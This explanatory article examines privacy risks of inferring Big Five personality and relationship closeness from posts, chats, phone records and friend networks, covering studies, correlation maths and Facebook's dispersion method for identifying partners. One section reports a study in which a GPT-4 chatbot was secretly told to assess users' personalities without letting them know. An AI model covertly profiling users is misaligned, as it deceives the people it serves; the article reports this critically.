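# Privacy risks of inferring personality and relationship closeness from user data, and methods that ask people to disclose less

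## What personality and closeness estimates are, and what disclosing less means

Trait inference means using data a person has produced to estimate something they have not stated, such as their personality or how close they are to another person. Software can do this with social media posts, private messages, contact lists and conversations with AI assistants. People mostly write their messages for reasons other than having their traits estimated, so some researchers have looked for methods that reach similar estimates while collecting much less data.

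Suppose a company runs a dating app and wants to know whether two of its users will get on. It could read years of their posts, which requires nothing from the users but collects everything they have written. It could give each of them a ten-question personality test, which collects only ten answers and lets them see what each question is about. Or it could have them play a word game like the one in *Tacit Understanding Game (TUG)* (Li, Unnikrishnan and Agrawal, 2025), which was tested with 15 couples and pairs of friends. In each of ten rounds, both players see a keyword and the same 20 words, and each picks the three to five words that seem to go best with the keyword. The game collects 30 to 50 words from each player, who probably cannot tell what those words reveal.

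In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish active assessment, in which a system asks people questions, from passive assessment, in which it analyses text they have already written. They judge that standardised questionnaires are still more reliable and easier to interpret than estimates by language models, and that the advantages of language models are automation and low cost.

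### Personality and closeness

Personality traits are relatively stable patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving that differ from person to person. Human languages have thousands of words for them, but the words overlap: people who are anxious also tend to be fearful, and organised people tend to be hardworking. In the mid-twentieth century psychologists used these overlaps to condense the list, and the result was the Big Five. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, describe the five as follows:

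- Openness covers intellectual curiosity, imagination and sensitivity to art.
- Conscientiousness covers organisation, productivity and responsibility.
- Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and a tendency to positive emotions.
- Agreeableness covers compassion, respectfulness and trust.
- Neuroticism covers anxiety, depression and emotional volatility.

Each trait is a continuum, so an introvert is someone with a low extraversion score. Schwaba and colleagues also warn that the five-trait scheme is only a useful description. Other trait structures emerge in other languages and cultures, humour falls outside the five traits, and anger is a mixture of low agreeableness and high neuroticism.

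Relationship closeness is how emotionally connected and mutually involved two people are. *Introducing IOS11 as an extended interactive version* (Baader, Starmer and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the quality of a relationship as a person perceives it, so two friends can give different answers about the same friendship. An older approach is based on interdependence, meaning how often two people meet, how many different activities they share and how strongly one influences the other. In committed romantic relationships, closeness is hard to tell apart from intimacy. *What Matters in a Relationship* (Józefacka, Szpakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) quotes the psychologists who designed one of the standard questionnaires, who call the two "conceptual twins".

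Closeness differs from tie strength and compatibility. Tie strength is how strong a link between two people is, and network researchers often estimate it from contact and shared friends without asking how either person feels. Compatibility is a forecast of how well two people would get on, even if they have never met. The dating company in the example wants to estimate compatibility, but the usual closeness questionnaires are designed for people who already have a relationship.

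Three short questionnaires recur in this field.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Sample item | How people answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-10 (ten-item Big Five Inventory) | The Big Five, with two items for each trait | "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable" | 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) |
| URCS (Unidimensional Relationship Closeness Scale) | Closeness to one named person, with twelve items | "My relationship with ____ is close" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
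| IOS scale (Inclusion of Other in the Self) | Closeness to one named person, with a single item | Which pair of circles best describes your relationship with X? | A choice among seven pairs of circles, from separate to almost completely overlapping |

Some BFI-10 items count in reverse. *How Personality and Communication Patterns Affect Online ad-hoc Teams Under Pressure* gives the scoring key, in which agreeing that one "is reserved" lowers the extraversion score. The URCS score is the average of the twelve answers. Sedgewick, Leppanen and Tchanturia (2019), in *The Friendship Questionnaire, autism, and gender differences*, cite population averages of 6.00 for romantic couples and 5.02 for same-sex friends, so most people who rate a partner or a friend land in the upper part of the scale. (Li, Unnikrishnan and Agrawal describe the URCS answers as a "7-point IOS scale", but the two are separate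 instruments.)

The IOS scale shows how little a closeness questionnaire can require people to disclose. Its designers wanted a compact substitute for the Relationship Closeness Inventory, a 69-item questionnaire based on interdependence. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015), in *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, gave people both. The inventory takes 10 to 15 minutes and covers how many hours the respondent spent alone with the other person in the past week, which of 38 activities they did together, and how far the other person influences matters such as spending and marriage plans. The IOS scale takes less than a minute and collects one number. Tests of short and adaptive questionnaires address how well such short scales measure closeness.

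### Self-report as the yardstick

There is no independent record of a trait such as extraversion, so researchers mostly judge the accuracy of an estimate by comparing it with what people say about themselves. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) takes this typical approach, comparing a language model's estimates with each participant's own BFI-10 answers, which it treats as "ground truth". Relying on self-reports is harder to defend for personality than for closeness. If closeness is a feeling about a relationship, the person who has the feeling is the obvious one to ask.

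One problem is that people judge themselves by different standards. Two people who go out equally often may answer differently when asked whether they are sociable, because they have different ideas of what "sociable" means. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) calls this the reference effect.

People also have blind spots about themselves. In *Knowing Others and Being Known*, the psychologist Simine Vazire recalls that trusting self-reports was standard practice when she entered graduate school. She set out to test this practice by comparing people's self-ratings, and ratings by their friends and family, with how they behaved. Some participants came to the laboratory, where researchers might observe how anxious they became while giving a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Others wore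 a small audio recorder that automatically captured snippets of their daily lives for up to a week.

Overall, the self-ratings were no more accurate than the ratings by friends and family. They were more accurate for traits that others cannot easily see, such as anxiety, and less accurate for traits that people strongly want or do not want to have, such as intelligence. Self-ratings of intelligence were almost unrelated to actual intelligence. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) turned this pattern into a model and tested it on 165 people, who rated themselves and were each rated by four friends and up to four strangers.

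When software disagrees with a questionnaire, the questionnaire may be the one that is wrong, and a program that reproduced its results perfectly would also miss whatever the questionnaire misses. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in March 2026, still relied on self-ratings and did not compare the AI's judgments with those of friends or family, as the University of Michigan acknowledged in its news item on the study. Better measures, such as a week of audio recordings, are far more intrusive than ten questions.

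### What people disclose, what others infer, and who learns it

Self-disclosure means telling a person or system something personal about oneself. Privacy also depends on what others infer from that information and who receives it. For example, a woman might write to a friend that she has slept badly before every presentation this month. She has told one friend about her poor sleep, but the messaging company's software might infer that she is high in neuroticism. The company could then sell that score to a recruiter.

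A protective measure can change one of these things without changing the others. If she deletes half her messages, she discloses less, but the remaining half may support the same inference. If the software runs on her own phone and the score never leaves it, the inference is unchanged, but the recruiter doesn't learn the score.

The target trait is the characteristic that a system is designed to estimate. Collateral inference is working out anything else about a person from the data collected for that purpose. For example, a company that reads years of someone's posts to estimate extraversion also acquires material about their illnesses, debts, religion and love affairs. A low-disclosure method collects only as much personal material as it needs to estimate the target trait, and is mainly meant to reduce collateral inference.

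Disclosing less cannot eliminate the privacy risk, because a personality trait is informative in itself. Schwaba and colleagues report that personality traits predict people's health, wealth, work and love lives as strongly as any other individual differences psychologists can measure. Anyone who holds an accurate neuroticism score can therefore make some guess about a person's mental health, whether the score came from ten answers or ten thousand messages.

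Closeness adds a difficulty because it always involves two people. Someone who fills in the URCS about a named friend discloses something about that friend, who may not know the questionnaire exists.

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect only the data necessary for a stated purpose. European data protection law requires it. The principle limits collection more when the purpose is specific. A researcher who only needs to tell close friends from acquaintances would find it hard to justify asking 69 questions when one is enough, but almost any data could count as necessary if a company's purpose is "to improve our recommendations".

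The principle also barely covers where information goes once an organisation has it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addresses this with contextual integrity, the view that privacy means information flowing by the norms of its setting. She describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression has lost no privacy, even though the disclosure is very personal. If the doctor passes the same fact to the patient's employer, the flow breaks the norms of medicine, however short the fact is.

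On this view, using even a small amount of data can be wrong. Li, Unnikrishnan and Agrawal call their word game privacy-preserving because players never have to state private traits, which fairly describes what players disclose. But they also suggest that employers could use the game to assess team dynamics "quickly and unobtrusively". The clicks would be the same as in a game between friends, but they would go to a manager, and players who thought the game was just entertainment would not have agreed to that.

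### How to read a correlation

Most studies of trait inference report accuracy as a correlation (r), which shows how closely the estimates follow the measured values, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A negative correlation means that the estimates tend to fall as the measured values rise.

A correlation of 0.3 means little to most readers, but it converts into something more familiar. Suppose software tries only to say whether a person is above or below the median on some trait. A coin would be right half the time. If the estimates and the measured scores are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and one scatters evenly around a straight-line function of the other), the software is right with probability

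1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from a geometric argument. If the estimate E and the measured score M are both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then M = rE + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is random noise unrelated to E. When each person is plotted as a point with coordinates E and Z, the cloud of points is round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The estimate is above its median in the half-plane where E is positive, and the measured score is above its median in another half-plane, tilted against the first. The two half-planes overlap in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and an equal wedge on the opposite side contains the people for whom both scores are below the median. The formula is the combined angle of the two wedges divided by the full circle, 2π.

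| Correlation | Right side of the median |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.58 | 70% |
| 1 | 100% |

The value 0.58 is the one that Li, Unnikrishnan and Agrawal report for the word game on their 15 pairs.

These percentages are averages over everyone, and many of the errors involve people near the middle. The software is more accurate for people whose estimates are far from the mean. At r = 0.58, someone whose estimate is two standard deviations above the mean is above the median about 92% of the time; at r = 0.3, the figure is about 74%. A modest correlation can therefore expose a few people much more than others.

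A correlation does not change if every estimate is too high by the same amount, so some studies also report the average size of the error. If people answer a questionnaire a little differently each time, even a perfect estimate of the underlying trait will have a correlation below 1 with their scores.

For that reason, ratings by other people are a more useful standard of comparison than a perfect correlation of 1. According to *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, the correlation between self-ratings and ratings by others is usually between 0.30 and 0.55. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* reports averages for four samples, from 0.32 in Germany to 0.47 in Estonia. Agreement was highest on assertiveness, at 0.56. By the same conversion, raters at the usual level of agreement place a person on the same side of the median as the person's own answers do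 in roughly 60 to 69% of cases. Software whose estimates correlate at 0.4 with questionnaire scores is a poor guide to most individuals, but it agrees with their self-ratings about as well as many people who know them do.

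## Prediction studies of personality from posts, messages and chats

Early research on estimating personality from online data used Facebook Likes, which were users' public endorsements of pages on subjects such as films, musicians and brands. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that a statistical model could estimate the Big Five personality traits from a person's Likes. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell compared such estimates with the judgments of people's Facebook friends. The estimates from Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with people's self-ratings, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments.

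The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that let users take real personality tests and donate their profiles to research. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) used the same source to study text, which is now the usual material for these studies. People produce text on social media and in diaries, interviews and chats with AI assistants. Researchers have three main ways of turning it into a personality score.

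### Counting words, training a model, or just asking one

The oldest way to predict personality from text is to count words. A program looks up each word in a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories, such as positive emotion or family, and calculates the share of the text in each category. If 10 of 200 words are about family, the family share is 5%. A formula then combines the shares into a trait estimate, using weights that researchers derived from people with known questionnaire scores.

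StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) describes a study that tried to estimate narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy from the 15 most recent Facebook updates of each of 266 people. Software condensed each person's updates into measures such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. The researchers added age and gender, for a total of 144 measures per person, so the estimates did not depend on words alone. Simple word counts ignore context, so "I'm happy" and "I'm not happy" both add one to the count of positive words.

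A language model can take context into account. To train one to estimate personality, researchers need texts from people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire. They set some of these people aside, perhaps a fifth. In fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings until its estimates from the other people's texts come close to their questionnaire scores. Another method needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged, uses it to convert each text into a long list of numbers (an embedding), and fits a simple formula that estimates the scores from those numbers. With either method, the researchers test the estimates on the people they set aside, because accurate estimates for the others may only reflect memorisation.

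It is difficult to find enough people with both texts and personality scores. For the doctoral thesis *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, Matej Gjurković searched Reddit for users who had posted their own test results. The dataset contains 17 million comments by more than 10,000 users. Far more of them had posted a Myers-Briggs type (a popular scheme that many psychologists distrust) than Big Five scores. Predictions from models trained on the comments had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the Big Five scores, and extraversion was the easiest trait to estimate.

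A trained model may also learn something other than personality. Gjurković found age and gender much easier to predict than any trait, and both affect how people write. For example, young people use more slang and shorter sentences, which a model could treat as a sign of low conscientiousness. Some popular datasets are also flawed. According to PsyPost's *AI's personality reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds*, one is full of personality jargon, and another sorts everyone into "high" or "low" on each trait. A model can do well on the first just by detecting which personality type the writer keeps mentioning.

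Gjurković addressed this problem with a system that compares people's statements with questionnaire items. If someone writes that they spent a weekend alone and loved it, the system could match this to an item about being reserved and count it as evidence of low extraversion. Each score can be traced to particular statements, and the system can withhold a score when it finds too few.

The newest method, zero-shot prompting, needs no training data. The researcher gives a general-purpose language model a text and requests scores. Peters and Matz told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the text on the Big Five from 1 to 5 and to reply only with the numbers. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* used a prompt that cast the model as a social psychologist and could also include a request to state its confidence in each score. The stated confidence was a poor guide to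 accuracy.

This method matters for privacy mainly because it is easy. As Peters and Matz point out, estimating personality automatically used to require a large collection of texts and questionnaire scores. Now it requires only the texts and access to a chatbot. Checking the estimates' accuracy still requires questionnaire scores, but someone who doesn't care about accuracy can skip that check.

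### Facebook posts and diaries

Peters and Matz tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 people, using each person's 200 most recent status updates, or about 3,400 words on average. They divided the updates into batches of 20, had the models score each batch three times, and averaged the results. The average correlation with self-ratings was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. An earlier model trained specifically on Facebook posts had averaged 0.37, so the lack of such training reduced accuracy fairly little.

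Marengo and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, obtained similar results from two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to score personality traits, then averaged the scores across both models and several points in time. The averaged scores correlated with those from a ten-item questionnaire at 0.31 for openness, 0.27 for extraversion, 0.24 for agreeableness, 0.23 for conscientiousness and 0.18 for neuroticism.

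The two models' estimates correlated much more strongly with each other than with the users' self-reports. Correlations between the models ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. The estimates were also fairly stable over time, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 between those from posts two years apart. So both models pick up something consistent in the posts, but it isn't quite what people report about themselves. It might be a shared mistake, such as treating cheerful posts as a sign of extraversion, or it might be the impression that users make on other people. Ratings by the users' friends would help to tell these apart.

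The most favourable results for untrained models come from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, a March 2026 study by Aidan Wright and colleagues. The study had more than 160 participants, according to the University of Michigan. Some recorded whatever was passing through their minds, and others kept daily video diaries. Seven commercial models scored the transcripts, and their averaged scores matched self-ratings better than the scores of single models did.

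Wright and colleagues report that the personality scores agreed with self-ratings at least as well as other people's ratings usually do (roughly 0.30 to 0.55). The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. These were collateral inferences from recordings in which people talked about their day or whatever was on their minds.

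*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* used the same scoring approach to estimate symptoms of psychological problems. Participants spent about a minute each day describing on video the day's most significant event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. The videos averaged 120 words.

### Chats with AI assistants

How much people's chats with an AI assistant reveal about their personality depends heavily on what the assistant is set up to find out, as *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) showed in an early experiment.

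One study randomly assigned 566 Americans to one of three GPT-4 chatbots with different hidden instructions. The first was told to work out the user's Big Five traits through natural conversation, the second to get to know the user, and the third only to be a helpful assistant. Each participant sent 15 messages, then completed a 60-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4 separately estimated their traits from the transcript.

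| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's personality | 0.443 | 0.245 to 0.640 |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | 0.066 to 0.373 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | −0.004 to 0.209 |

The instruction to the chatbot, which users could not see, made a difference, but telling users to have a real conversation rather than use the chatbot however they liked made no significant difference. The instruction to assess users included the words "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". Participants knew that they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about, and they found the assessing chatbot about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the one that was getting to know them. They rated the plain assistant as less natural and less humanlike than either.

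This experiment suggests that it is risky to rely on users to notice when a system is profiling them. A company could have nearly quadrupled the accuracy of its estimates by changing a few sentences that users never saw, and users would have enjoyed the conversation more.

However, fifteen messages to a plain assistant are far fewer than a regular user writes. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected the real ChatGPT histories of 668 people, which contained 62,090 chats, or about 93 per person. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three levels of each trait.

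The models did better than chance for some combinations of trait and topic. Cögendez and colleagues highlight extraversion, for which accuracy was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This improvement is relative, so if the baseline were one in three, as with blind guessing among three equally large groups, the model would be right 48% of the time. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports that the highest accuracy for any trait was 61%. She adds that agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to estimate, conscientiousness was the hardest, and longer histories gave better results.

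These figures probably understate what is possible, because RoBERTa is much weaker than the language models behind current assistants. But testing many combinations of traits and topics will produce some high figures by chance, so 44% is not a typical result.

Conversations designed to reveal personality again do better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people answered 20 open questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash asking follow-ups. One question was whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after a long, exhausting day. The correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness is about 0.04 to 0.64. The participants also knew the study was about personality, and many questions resemble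 questionnaire items in everyday language, so the method is closer to an oral personality test than to hidden profiling.

### The interview benchmark

Untrained models performed worst on a set of 555 interviews with American adults about the previous day and about stressful or positive experiences. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* had three models estimate BFI-10 scores from the transcripts, for the 518 adults whose scores were complete. The highest correlation for any of the five traits was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and some were negative. The published version, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), added a fourth model and reached the same conclusion.

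The models gave nearly the same answers when they scored the same transcript again, which can make software look reliable even when it is wrong. They also rated people more favorably than people rated themselves, placing nearly 300 more of them in the "high" category for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same interviews to compare prompting with training. Without training, GPT-5 mini reached at most 0.158. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest.

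| Trait | GPT-5 mini, untrained | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.158 | 0.686 and 0.718 |
| Agreeableness | 0.067 | 0.626 and 0.631 |
| Neuroticism | −0.026 | 0.422 and 0.403 |
| Extraversion | −0.092 | 0.389 and 0.172 |
| Openness | −0.034 | −0.085 and −0.138 |

A correlation of 0.718 would be extraordinary, far higher than most friends and relatives achieve when judging someone's personality. In *Language-based AI modeling of personality traits and pathology from life narrative interviews*, a fine-tuned model reached correlations above 0.40 on the life stories of 1,409 older adults, which the researchers considered a large effect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Although the 0.718 result came from a test group of only about 104 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.61 to 0.80.

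The way the researchers assembled the sample might explain it. The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or traumatic event, first-year students and other adults. Interviewers asked these groups different questions. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, for example, a model could predict conscientiousness fairly well just by recognising who was a firefighter. This would also fit with a simpler model doing worse when it had more training data. Its correlations averaged 0.312 when Zhu and colleagues trained it on 82 people, but 0.267 when they trained it on 414. A few dozen interviews may be enough to learn to tell five groups apart. The researchers suggest instead that the drop came from a setting they had not tuned. Calculating the correlations within each group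 would show how much of the accuracy comes from recognising groups.

Studies also disagree about whether training is necessary. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that agreement with self-ratings rose as researchers customised the model more, and that untrained language models did worst. But in *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed as well as or better than a model built for the task on simulated job interviews with 685 participants.

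### Why the results differ

The kind of text seems to matter most. Correlations are highest when a chatbot asks questions that bear on personality, lower for ordinary posts, and lowest for requests to an assistant. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their interviews gave untrained models less evidence of personality than the unconstrained recordings that Wright and colleagues used. Almost anyone would sound anxious describing a frightening call-out, so a firefighter who does may not be an anxious person. When people talk about whatever comes to mind, their choice of subject may also be informative.

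Poor results can also come from how researchers prepare the text. For the 2025 benchmark, they removed punctuation and common words such as "I" and "not" from the transcripts. This loses a lot of information, since "not happy" becomes "happy". But it can't fully explain the poor results, because the 2026 study kept the transcripts in conversational form and its untrained model did no better.

More text improves predictions, but the gains level off. On the interviews, the first 100 words gave correlations below 0.06 for most traits, and the first 1,000 words gave correlations of up to 0.219. The full transcripts, which averaged almost 3,000 words, did no better overall. Peters and Matz likewise found that most correlations came close to their maximum well before the models had seen all 200 posts. Deleting half of a long history may therefore barely reduce the accuracy of a personality estimate,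 although it also removes any other information in those posts.

The wording of the prompt makes a smaller difference. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, got better results when they asked the model to fill in the BFI-10 as the person would and then calculated the traits from its answers. Asking models to reason step by step before giving a score brought little or no improvement on the interviews.

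Averaging over several models helps because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose that each of k models produces estimates with a correlation of r with the self-ratings, and that any two models' estimates have a correlation of q with each other. If all the estimates are on the same scale, the correlation between their average and the self-ratings is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q))

Averaging raises the correlation with self-ratings because it reduces the overall spread of the estimates but leaves the part that tracks the self-ratings unchanged. With r = 0.25 and q = 0.7, which is about how closely the models of Marengo and Settanni agreed, averaging two models gives a correlation of 0.27 and averaging seven gives 0.29. The correlation cannot exceed 0.30 however many models are added, because averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share.

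The questionnaires also differ in length. Peters, Cerf and Matz used 60 items, while the Italian study and the interview benchmark used ten. Short questionnaires give noisier scores, which limits how strongly any estimate can correlate with them. Even a perfect estimate of the underlying trait would correlate with the scores only at the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. In the interview sample, the usual measure of reliability was 0.429 for openness and 0.693 for conscientiousness, which would limit the correlations to about 0.65 and 0.83. Low correlations are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of poor prediction, but noisy scores can't explain why some correlations were around zero.

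GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini are also small, cheap models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Their failures and the correlation of 0.158 therefore don't establish a limit on what language models can infer from an interview.

### What modest accuracy means for one person and for a population

The evidence suggests a correlation of about 0.3 between people's self-ratings of personality and an untrained model's estimates from their ordinary posts. Suppose a company uses such estimates to find the most neurotic tenth of its users. If the estimates and self-ratings are jointly normal, only 22% of the people it picks belong to that tenth by their self-ratings.

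| Correlation | Example | Share of those picked who belong to the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Picking at random | 10% |
| 0.117 | Fifteen messages to a plain assistant | 14% |
| 0.3 | Facebook posts | 22% |
| 0.443 | A chatbot told to assess personality | 29% |

An employer who rejected applicants on this basis would be wrong about most of them. The errors may also differ by gender. Peters and Matz found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave women higher scores than men for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, although the women had not rated themselves significantly higher on these traits. For several traits, the scores matched men's self-ratings less closely than women's.

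An advertiser or propagandist can tolerate many more errors, because a message sent to the wrong person costs almost nothing. With a million users and a correlation of 0.3, the company's list would have 100,000 names. About 22,000 of them would be correct, compared with 10,000 on a random list. As a group, the people on the list would be about half a standard deviation more neurotic than average. According to Desmarais, the Zurich researchers who ran the ChatGPT study considered the risk to any one user quite small but warned of "major risks at large scale", such as disinformation or political propaganda campaigns.

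## Prediction studies of closeness from networks and conversations

Software can estimate how close two people are from records of when they contact each other and which friends they share, without reading anything they write. Most research on this dates from 2009 to 2021, when Facebook, Twitter and phone records were the main sources of data. Researchers usually set out to measure tie strength.

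In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that a tie is strong when two people spend a lot of time with each other, feel strongly about each other, confide in each other and do each other favours. A database contains traces of time and confiding, such as the number of calls and the use of intimate words, but not the feelings themselves.

### Frequency, recency and intimate words

Gilbert and Karahalios (2009), in *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media*, built an early model for predicting the strength of Facebook friendships. According to a blog post by Zuckerman, they asked 35 university staff and students about 2,184 of their Facebook friendships, including how strong each relationship was. The model used 70 indicators, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Predicting tie strength with social media*. It distinguished strong ties from weak ones with over 85% accuracy. How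 impressive that is depends on the mix of friendships. If 70% were weak, for example, labeling every friendship weak would be 70% accurate.

The best single indicator of closeness was how long ago two people had last communicated, and the second best was how long ago they had first communicated. Facebook studies from this period also found that intimate words helped predict closeness, and that public wall posts were often as informative as private messages. An outsider who sees only the public posts may therefore be able to infer closeness almost as well as someone who can also read the private messages.

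In Gilbert's *Predicting Tie Strength in a New Medium*, a Twitter application based on the Facebook model estimated the strength of more than 200,000 relationships for people in 52 countries. The patent application *Tie Strength Prediction and Social Media Filtration* suggests more broadly that most social media share a "signature" model of tie strength. Patent applicants benefit from making broad claims, and a model that runs on a new platform may not be accurate there.

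Phone records contain no message text, so they better isolate how well contact alone predicts closeness. *A Machine Learning Approach to Predicting Continuous Tie Strengths* (Flamino, Szymanski and colleagues, 2021) used almost 7.5 million calls and texts from a study that followed up to 196 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each record gave only the time, the two people, the type of contact and its length. Once a semester, the students listed up to 20 people they spent a lot of time with and answered questions about them, including how close they felt. The researchers used the answers to rank the people each student listed, then tried to reproduce the ranking from the phone records.

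Their learned models compare a student's contacts two at a time and predict which of the two is closer. A contact's score is the share of these comparisons in which the model predicts that contact to be closer. The researchers measured agreement with the students' rankings on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists), giving the most weight to the top places.

| Basis of the estimated ranking | Agreement with the student's ranking |
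|---|---|
| Random order | 0.037 |
| Shared friends | 0.064 |
| Time since first contact | 0.234 |
| Time since last contact | 0.307 |
| Frequency of contact | 0.320 |
| Total number of calls and texts | 0.363 |
| Model combining the four contact measures | 0.450 |
| Neural network reading the whole sequence of contacts | 0.481 |

Patterns over time can reveal closeness that simple counts of calls and texts miss. For one student, the learned models raised a friend's score when the two became close, although they rarely called or texted each other. The same student's estimated tie strength with a new romantic partner rose suddenly. Someone with only the phone bill could therefore notice a new relationship around the time it starts.

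Shared friends barely helped predict closeness in this study, partly because the researchers had full records only for the participating students and knew little about whom the students' other contacts knew. A phone company or social network can see many more of those connections.

### Dispersion: finding someone's partner from a map of their friends

Backstrom and Kleinberg (2014), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, had that wider view because Lars Backstrom worked at Facebook. For users who had declared a spouse or partner, they hid the partner's identity and tried to infer it from the pattern of friendships alone.

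Choosing the friend who shares the most friends with a user often fails to identify the user's partner, because colleagues and classmates form groups in which everybody knows everybody. Two colleagues may share 50 friends and hardly like each other. A partner tends to know a few people from each part of the user's life, such as a sister, a school friend and some colleagues, who don't know one another.

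Suppose Ana's eight friends on a social network are her partner Ben, her sister Hana, a school friend named Ivan and five colleagues. In the drawing, lines connect friends who know each other, and the five colleagues in the box all know one another. The drawing leaves Ana out because she knows everyone.

```
          Hana      Ivan
             \      /
              \    /
               Ben
              /    \
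    +--------/------\--------+
    |     Carl      Dina     |
    |     Ed    Flo    Gus   |
    +------------------------+
```

Ben's dispersion is the number of pairs of friends he shares with Ana that meet two conditions. The two people must not know each other, and they must have no friend in common within Ana's network, apart from Ana and Ben. Ben and Ana share Hana, Ivan, Carl and Dina, who make six pairs. Carl and Dina know each other, so only the other five pairs count, and Ben's dispersion is 5.

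Carl shares five friends with Ana: Ben and Carl's colleagues Dina, Ed, Flo and Gus. The colleagues all know one another, and Ben knows Dina, so those pairs don't count toward Carl's dispersion. Ben doesn't know Ed, Flo or Gus, but they also know Dina, so those pairs don't count either, and Carl's dispersion is 0.

| Ana's friend | Friends shared with Ana | Dispersion | Dispersion divided by shared friends |
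|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Carl or Dina | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ed, Flo or Gus | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hana or Ivan | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Counting shared friends would pick Carl or Dina as Ana's partner, while dispersion picks Ben. Dividing by the number of shared friends keeps people from scoring highly just for having many. On the Facebook data, this version identified the right partner 48.0% of the time. Recursive dispersion repeats the calculation, giving more weight to shared friends who have high scores. It reached 50.6%, about twice the 24.7% for counting shared friends. Random guessing would have been right at most 2% of the time, because every user had at least 50 friends.

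| How often the top-ranked friend is the partner | All users | Married | In a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most shared friends | 24.7% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
| Recursive dispersion | 50.6% | 60.7% | 34.4% |
| Most photos together | 41.5% | 44.9% | 34.7% |
| Profile the user views most | 30.1% | 21.0% | 44.1% |

Dispersion works best for established couples, because partners need time to meet each other's friends. Profile views worked better than dispersion for unmarried couples who had announced their relationship less than a year before. A model that combined 120 measures of the network and of users' activity correctly identified the partner 70.5% of the time.

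Some of the measure's errors also reveal information about users' relationships. For married users, the person with the highest recursive dispersion was the spouse or a family member more than 75% of the time. In unmarried relationships up to a year old, users whose partner the measure missed were roughly 50% more likely to list themselves as single 60 days later. A company that calculates dispersion to decide whose posts to show someone can therefore also use it to predict a break-up, though only weakly.

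These hit rates apply only to people whose Facebook profile names another user as their partner. Telling whether someone has a partner at all is much harder, because single people also have friends and relatives who know people in several of their social circles. When Backstrom and Kleinberg tried to distinguish single users from those in any relationship, predictions from network measures were right 61.6% of the time, barely better than the 59.8% from always guessing the more common answer.

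### The social bow tie and types of relationship

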